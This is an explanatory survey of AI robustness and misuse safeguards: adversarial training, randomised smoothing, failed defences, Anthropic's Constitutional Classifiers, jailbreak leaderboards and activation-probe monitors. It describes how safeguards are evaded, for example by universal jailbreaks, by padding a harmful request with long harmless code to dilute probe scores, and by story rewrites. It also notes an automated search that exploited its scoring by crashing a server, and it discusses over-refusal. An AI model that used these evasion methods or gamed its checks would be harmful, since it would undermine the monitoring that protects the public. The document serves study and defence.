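Robust networks also need to be larger and need far more training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against strong attacks could fail to learn anything and give every picture the same label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that a typical adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. To reach 73.71%, they trained a large network on 300 million artificial pictures, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures.

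They then projected that, with more scale, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. By their estimate, matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times what they used for their best network, and would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years. These projections extend far beyond the experiments behind them, and better methods could change them. Amini and colleagues, for example, gained another 1.6 points with almost no extra computing.

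The ceiling is partly due to the benchmark. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong, and the team classed 727 of them as no longer clearly showing the original object. In some, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those 727 raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, which means it still gets about a fifth of the remaining pictures wrong.

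### Protection against one kind of change

All these scores assume that the attacker changes each input value by no more than a set amount. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that limit. It kept a good deal of resistance when they measured the size of the change differently, but such transfer is unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noted that training on one measure gives only limited robustness under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks under several measures and reported failures that tests with the usual measure had missed.

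Real attackers don't have to stay within these limits. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, which is outside the set of changes the network trained on. Developers can train against several kinds of change at once, but they have to think of each kind first.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

The only evidence that most RobustBench entries are robust is that they have withstood attacks. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that a small change to a picture will not change its label. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the network gives most often. A small change to the original picture cannot alter the distribution of noisy copies very much, so a label with a large majority must remain the most common.

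If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's share is at least *p*, with *p* above one half, the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An alteration of length *r* can reduce the winner's share to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which is above one half when *r* is less than *R*.

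With σ at 0.5 and a winning share of 80%, *R* is about 0.42. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture equally, this covers a change of only about 2/255 per number. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a winning share of about 99.975%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 noisy copies of one picture, all given the same label. More noise increases *R* for a given share but also makes the picture harder to recognise.

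The guarantee holds against any attack that keeps its changes below the stated length, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing cannot provide that assurance. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, so the label may still be wrong.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation than adversarial training, and their papers often reported excellent results that did not last. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven mainly made the network harder to attack with standard tools, without removing the weakness. Tailored attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with their original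 claim.

The following year, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidance on testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which observed that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". The share of defences tested against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they examined, using only well-known tools. Many of the original teams had tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without adapting it.

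The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. New attacks got past all 12, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

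Across these three studies, 32 of 34 defences failed wholly or partly. The researchers chose which defences to test, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a defence's first results are weak evidence of robustness, even when its developers have tried to test it properly.

Experts disagree about how well a standard test can measure robustness. RobustBench's maintainers hold that a fixed test can accurately estimate the robustness of most networks if they restrict which kinds may enter. Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive testing, which tailors attacks to each defence, cannot be automated. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) provides evidence for the second view. It reports that on CIFAR-100, the standard test AutoAttack succeeded against a new defence 52% of the time, while a tailored attack succeeded more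 than 85% of the time. RobustBench also invites tailored attacks and reports the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

A defence should therefore be tested by attackers who know how it works, have ample time and computing power, and gain nothing if it passes. Until it has withstood their attacks, the date of its first paper is a doubtful starting point for measuring the lag between demonstration and dependable use.

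### Why language models are harder

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had trained language models on examples of attacks. One, Circuit Breakers, targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, targeted prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. The new attacks succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, which had been public for about three months, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for the attacks in the standard test.

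All three defences relied on attacks prepared in advance, which Nasr and colleagues see as a repeat of a mistake made in early work on images. Mądry and colleagues' method instead searches for new attacks against the current network throughout training. Nasr and colleagues argue that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack included in the search.

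Doing the same with a language model is difficult for two reasons. First, there is no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit. A limit that allowed only small changes to the text would exclude attacks that rewrite a request completely, yet allow one-word changes that reverse its meaning. The guarantee from randomised smoothing has the same problem, because it also depends on a measure of distance.

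The second reason is that searching for attacks takes a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues needed seven search steps for each CIFAR-10 picture. One well-known automatic method for language models uses about 256,000 queries to produce a single short attack, and people still find attacks that automated searches miss. Because these searches are slow and incomplete, developers who rely on them are not training against worst-case attacks.

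Adversarial training may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how much effort each defence added. A model trained on known attacks may stop people who copy an old prompt from a website, even if it cannot stop an expert. A company can reasonably use adversarial training for that purpose, provided it doesn't treat a low success rate for old attacks as proof of safety.

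### Where adversarial training stands now

Adversarial training is still the standard starting point for making image networks robust, and newer methods, such as the one from Amini and colleagues, build on it. RobustBench offers more than 80 robust networks for download and lists uses for them beyond security, including adapting networks to new tasks and making them easier to interpret. Language model developers can combine adversarial training with a different approach to robustness, which is to place classifiers around the model.

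The first production use of adversarial training is hard to date, because adding known attacks to a model's training data is hard to distinguish from ordinary safety training. Dependable use is easier to judge because, unlike with RLHF, there is enough evidence to settle the question, and it is unfavourable. The best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of small images under the narrow kind of attack it was trained to resist.

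We can therefore give only a minimum for the lag to dependable use, measured up to Bunzel's survey in July 2026. That minimum is eleven and a half years counting from Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstration in December 2014, or nine years counting from Mądry and colleagues' stronger method in June 2017.

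## How did misuse classifiers become affordable, and which developers use them?

A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks a conversation for dangerous requests and answers and can block them. A developer can retrain it soon after a new attack appears, whereas retraining the main model is slow and expensive. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a system from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It reached customers about four months after Anthropic published it, and eight months later a new design had cut its running cost by more than 95%.

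Anthropic built the system to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single ways of prompting that get detailed forbidden answers to nearly every question in a field, such as chemical weapons. An amateur trying to make a weapon has to get many steps right, so an occasional answer is of limited use. If the amateur has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps and cannot retry, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%.

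### Written rules and invented conversations

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what Claude may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry was on the permitted side, and purifying restricted chemicals was on the forbidden side.
2. They had a language model with no training in refusal write questions and answers for both sides.
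3. They multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They trained two more language models on the results, along with a stock of harmless conversations, to tell the two sides apart.

The first classifier reads the user's message. The second estimates, after each token of Claude's reply, the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Checking each token this way lets users still read the reply while Claude is writing it.

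Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless answers. Most of the work between the first prototype and the product went into improving that trade-off.

### From 44% refusals to 0.38%

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

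Anthropic traced one apparently successful report to a software fault. The classifier had triggered correctly, but the surrounding code then let through up to 128 more tokens.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. This also makes the red-teaming result less impressive, since a filter that blocks almost half of all traffic will block many attacks too.

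To fix this, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, varied the training examples more, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the work, reports that the new classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations that could have been chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

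However, the improved version had an easier task than the prototype because its rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is more than four times the rate under the narrower rules but still far below the prototype's 44%.

### The launch in May 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system for a week. 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader immediately told people whether an answer was good enough and the company left the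 classifiers unchanged all week.

Anthropic started using the classifiers in production in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. That was about four months after the January paper, but the prototype was older than the paper. The two-month bug bounty came before publication, so the prototype existed by November 2024 at the latest. It guarded a version of Claude from June 2024, so it was probably not much older than that. The classifiers therefore took between about six and eleven months to go from working prototype to product.

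### How the running cost fell

The first design used separate classifiers for the question and the answer, and testers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

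They then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't affect the user, so the first stage can be oversensitive and run on little computing.

Suppose that running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The small classifier takes about a third as much and passes about 10% of exchanges to the large one, so the pair takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the activations Claude has already computed. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what the pair takes.

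When the system passes an exchange on to the large classifier, it averages that classifier's score with the probe's, weighting them nearly equally. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs. They counted an attack as successful if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

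| Design | Running cost (first design = 100) | Refusals per million on real traffic | Successful attacks in red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

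The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computing compares the final design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four designs. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of computing, which is consistent with the 29-fold figure, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

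### 3,800 false alarms a day, or 500

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. A service with a million exchanges a day would wrongly refuse 500 instead of 3,800, if each conversation in the earlier test counts as one exchange.

The 0.38% figure comes from the test on 5,000 conversations before the launch. On production traffic, the first design refused 0.073%, so the fair comparison is between 730 refusals a day and 500, a fall of about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even fewer. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore came before the later work, which made the classifiers much cheaper.

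The figure of 500 is also an upper limit on false alarms, because it includes every exchange that the system would have refused, and some of those may have been real attempts at misuse. It comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background.

A refusal rate of 0.05% across all users hides the effect on the people most likely to trigger a classifier, such as biologists. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for harmless chemistry questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to a fixed set of biology prompts after their release, and it shows that refusal rates can change from one week to the next. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. Some of these prompts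 are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, but SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask them.

### Is the cheaper version harder to break?

Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final design and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Their attempts succeeded about a quarter as often as attempts against the first design.

This comparison rests on only 14 successes by testers, 13 against the first design and one against the final design. If the two designs were equally easy to break, the final design would do this well by chance about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. Anthropic also changed the prizes, half of the questions and the model behind the classifiers between the two rounds. It is safer to conclude only that the final design is at least roughly as strong as the first, at a small fraction of the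 cost.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if nobody has claimed the prize for finding one. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third design in the table either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Two models held and two broke

OpenAI also described a two-stage system in 2025, in which a fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns biology and a slower one examines those that do. Google has used probes with its Gemini models. Knowing that a developer has classifiers is therefore less informative than knowing how well its safeguards work as a whole.

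In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, compared four developers in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It combined publicly known jailbreaking techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance, and tried them on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields.

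| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceX's AI division) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard alongside the results. To meet it, a model must withstand known and easily discovered combinations of these techniques in the fields tested. The standard requires only defences that other developers already run in production. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness the testers found was to a class of attack for which such a defence exists.

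Anthropic was the first developer to use these classifiers in production, launching them with Claude Opus 4. Fourteen months later, in July 2026, at least two of its largest rivals still lacked comparable protection.

### Why the rivals were behind

The cost of computing was a plausible reason for developers not to use misuse classifiers in 2025, when the classifiers added nearly a quarter to Anthropic's computing. That reason became weak in January 2026, when Anthropic published a design that added about 1%.

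Lack of know-how doesn't explain much of the gap either. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, so the developer evidently knew how to harden a model and had done so for biology. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, suggested several reasons in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, but stressed that he was guessing from outside the companies. He thought developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that small safety teams may never have reached chemical, nuclear and explosive threats. He also estimated that safeguards need about a year of testing and revision before they are good enough for a product. On that estimate, a company that began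 when Anthropic published its cheap design would not be ready until January 2027.

Harmful requests are also harder to tell from harmless ones in some fields. Ordinary programming can look much like preparation for a cyberattack, and AI developers earn much of their money from programming. In biology, they can block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones and lose less revenue. For example, when Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

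Anthropic and OpenAI have published their general methods, but a rival still has to produce its own training examples and decide which answers are dangerous. Gleave thinks developers in the same country could share this data privately at little cost, though none of them has much incentive to start.

Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks need fixing. FAR.AI has reported jailbreaks that one developer treated as an emergency and another said were not on its roadmap. A common scale would help, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed one. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

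### What a test of four models can support

The leaderboard is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were easy to break in July 2026. Hundreds of attacks worked, and FAR.AI's automatic grader rarely counted a failed attack as a success. When Timm and colleagues checked the grader against human judgements of 600 responses, they found a false positive rate of 2.3%.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are less certain. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

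The grader also missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI did find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the misses must have been spread unevenly across attacks. But they may still have left some strong attacks just short of the threshold.

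More importantly, the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas adaptive attackers got past all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. Gleave says finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models takes his team on the order of weeks. That is a serious obstacle for an amateur but not for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have already fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers know best. If so, Claude's result in FAR.AI's ranking is a weaker guide to how Claude would fare against other attackers.

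The comparison also cannot show that classifiers made the difference, because the four models differ in their refusal training, monitoring of reasoning and much else, and the leaderboard measures the combined effect. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who replayed a sample of attack prompts from the bug bounty against the same model with different safeguards. With refusal training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding a classifier for the user's message reduced this to 2%, and adding one for the reply reduced it to 0.5%. The prototype's high refusal rate must have helped, but the classifiers clearly accounted for most of the reduction.

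Another drawback of ranking models by resistance alone is that a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

All four developers run their models on their own computers, where they can put a classifier between the model and the user. People who download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can run it without one. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Constitutional Classifiers do not transfer to these models, so the technique's short lag can't be used to estimate how long safeguards for them will take.

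### Results since July 2026

Google has since released its Gemini 4 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, reports how often a single attempt breaks each model's safeguards:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

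If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 of them for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra once on a chemical question, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates show that a gap remained between the two companies' safeguards in November 2026, and that OpenAI's could still be broken too. They can't show whether Google now meets FAR.AI's standard, because one broken answer is much less than a universal jailbreak.

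The spread is wider across the industry. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

### How close the classifiers are to dependable use

Anthropic has come closer to showing dependable use of misuse classifiers than any developer has for RLHF or adversarial training, because it has published refusal rates on real traffic for four successive designs. It has not published the false negative rate on real traffic, which is much harder to measure because attacks that go unnoticed can't be counted. Anthropic also hasn't committed to keeping either rate within a set limit as models change.

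Dependable use is therefore "not shown", and the lag from the January 2025 paper is at least 22 months.

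## How did activation probes get from a 2016 paper into Gemini?

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the design that needs the least compute starts with a probe on the main model's activations. Two researchers introduced activation probes in October 2016 to study image classifiers, and by January 2026 Google was using them to detect misuse of Gemini, its main AI model.

### Thermometers for a neural network

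A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer of an image network to see how useful that layer was for recognising objects. They left the network itself unchanged. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points.

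In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw picture was wrong 99% of the time. The error rate fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the end of the network. Later layers hold information about the picture in a form that a simple classifier can use, although they cannot hold more of it than earlier layers do.

A language model produces a list of activations for every token, so a probe for text also needs a way to combine tokens. The simplest way, which came later, is to average their scores:

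score = *b* + (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are their activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w* and adds up the results. Training sets *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The system flags a text if its score is above a threshold.

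Suppose each token has only two activations, *w* is (2, −1), *b* is −1 and the threshold is 0. Three tokens with activations (1.0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.4) and (1.8, 0.6) score 1.5, 0 and 3.0. Adding *b* to their average of 1.5 gives the text a score of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the system flags it.

### Why a probe costs so little

A probe reuses the main model's activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a Reflection AI model that uses about 23 billion weights for each token. Running Beam takes roughly 46 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a linear probe on one of its layers would have 5,120 weights and take about 10,000 operations.

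A second language model that checked every message would have to process the whole text again. If it were as capable as the main model, it could double the cost of the service.

### The first safety monitors

Safety researchers took up probes as language models improved. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) lists work from 2023 to 2025 on probes for false statements, hazardous information and deception. An early probe for false statements later failed simple tests on new kinds of examples.

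McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on conversations GPT-4o had generated and tested them on six other datasets. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations by mistake, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried caught 55%, but the probes used about a millionth of the compute.

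The researchers concluded that neither was accurate enough to act alone where a false alarm would affect a user. A probe could still select conversations for a larger model to examine. Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. For example, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when they removed the word "emergency".

The same year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt worked badly on long prompts, because a lot of harmless text outweighed a little dangerous text. They instead computed a running average along the prompt and used its highest value.

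### Google's test on cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests resemble both ordinary programming requests and questions from people whose job is to fix security flaws. The probes check only the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its answers.

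The team made its test data different from its training data because real use would differ too. It trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. It then used a validation set of short attacks and ordinary traffic to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs. The test set added long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, none of which appeared in the other two sets. The ordinary traffic also changed, from prompts unrelated to programming in the validation set to prompts entirely about programming in the test set.

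The team made the long prompts by surrounding a request with public code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

### How a long text hides a short request

Suppose every harmful token scores 5, every harmless token scores −1 and the threshold is 0. A 60-token message with 20 harmful tokens has an average score of (100 − 40)/60 = 1, so the system flags it. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to almost −1 and the request gets through. The highest score is 5 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum flags both.

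An attention probe, another existing design, learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)(*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ)

Both sums run over all tokens, and *y*ⱼ is the output of a small network applied to token *j*'s activations. The learned list *v* gives the token's score, and *q* determines how much that score counts. If a harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in *q*·*y*), the 20 harmful tokens carry 99% of the weight in the short message. They carry only 0.3% in the long message, so the attention probe misses the request too.

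Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.006% for a 60-token message and 59% for a 900,000-token text.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and then takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 5 among nine scoring −1 gives a window score of −0.4, which is below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 5, give 5. The team also tried MultiMax, which finds the highest single-token score under each of several learned scoring rules and adds them up.

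| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
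| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines the errors on all nine test datasets, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Anthropic's remedy, in the second row, fixed the misses but wrongly flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts.

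McKenzie and colleagues had introduced the idea of taking the highest-scoring window, but in their own tests it did worse than plain averaging. They suggested that judging the stakes of a conversation often depends on all of it. Taking the maximum suits text where a few dangerous lines are surrounded by a lot of unrelated material.

The fourth row shows that the old attention design could also handle long prompts if the team trained it on them. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations from long prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's chips.

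### Asking a larger model about the doubtful cases

A cascade uses the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and sends prompts with scores in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the lower figure fits the cost better.

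The cascade's advantage in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error bars are wide, and the team chose the best operating point by looking at the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

Whether the probe alone matches a language model depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Under the final weighting, Flash had a lower weighted error than the selected probe, at 2.04% against 2.64%. The team had first given missed attacks a fifth of that weight, and the probe did better under that version, at 0.88% against 1.32%. The team changed the weighting because the first version led to very high miss rates.

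### A program that designs probes

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to search for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve has a language model rewrite a program many times, scores each version and builds on the best ones. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Without a hint from the team, it produced a design that takes maxima, much like MultiMax.

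During AlphaEvolve's search, the best design closed about half the gap between the original probe and a perfect one. The gain was smaller in the final comparison, where the weighted error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, about the same as for the team's own selected probe. The team thinks some of the apparent progress came from random variation between training runs. AlphaEvolve also had an advantage because its scoring included some long prompts, which the team had kept out of the training and validation of its own designs.

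An automatic search can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, some versions made the prompt so long that the server crashed. The scoring counted a missing reply as a success, so the researchers had to change it. The search still took a good deal of human work, since people had to build the test, find its loopholes and run it again.

### What probes still miss

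Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. It also missed 26% of conversations that turn malicious over several messages, and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. Only 41 of the training examples were multi-message attacks, so more data might help.

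Later work found weaknesses even without a determined attacker. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typos to each message. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe that read only the last token caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%. Probes that combined tokens from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. But when every second word contained a typo, even the attention and maximum designs lost about four points.

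Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger problem. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin trained probes on some collections of prompts and tested them on one they had left out, repeating this across 13 collections and three open-weight models. They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify that message. The probe read the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system discarded the instruction before the model replied. An earlier post by OpenAI's interpretability team, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, reported that asking the model a question and using a probe together worked better than either alone.

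The instruction raised the average AUC (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) by up to four percentage points. Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B" helped about as much as calling them "malicious" and "benign", but at a 1% false positive rate the descriptive names usually worked better.

Detection at a 1% false positive rate still varied widely. For Meta's Llama model, the probe with the named classes caught between 31% and 94% of malicious prompts, depending on the collection. For Alibaba's Qwen, the same instruction cut detection on one collection from 15% to 0.5%. A developer who doesn't know what the next attack will look like can't tell which of these figures to expect. The false positive rate is also 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier design.

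Newer probes do better on attacks like those in their training data. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from long sessions in which an AI system used software tools. The probe updates a running memory as it reads each token. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. On recorded attacks against Beam, it cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this result does not measure how well the probe would withstand attempts to evade it.

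### New methods, data and infrastructure

The 2016 probe was a new method, and so were the designs that could handle long prompts after training on short ones. Infrastructure could also have solved the long-prompt problem, but at 22 times the training cost, so the new designs avoided a large engineering expense. The cascade was an old idea that researchers had used in 2001 to find objects in images quickly.

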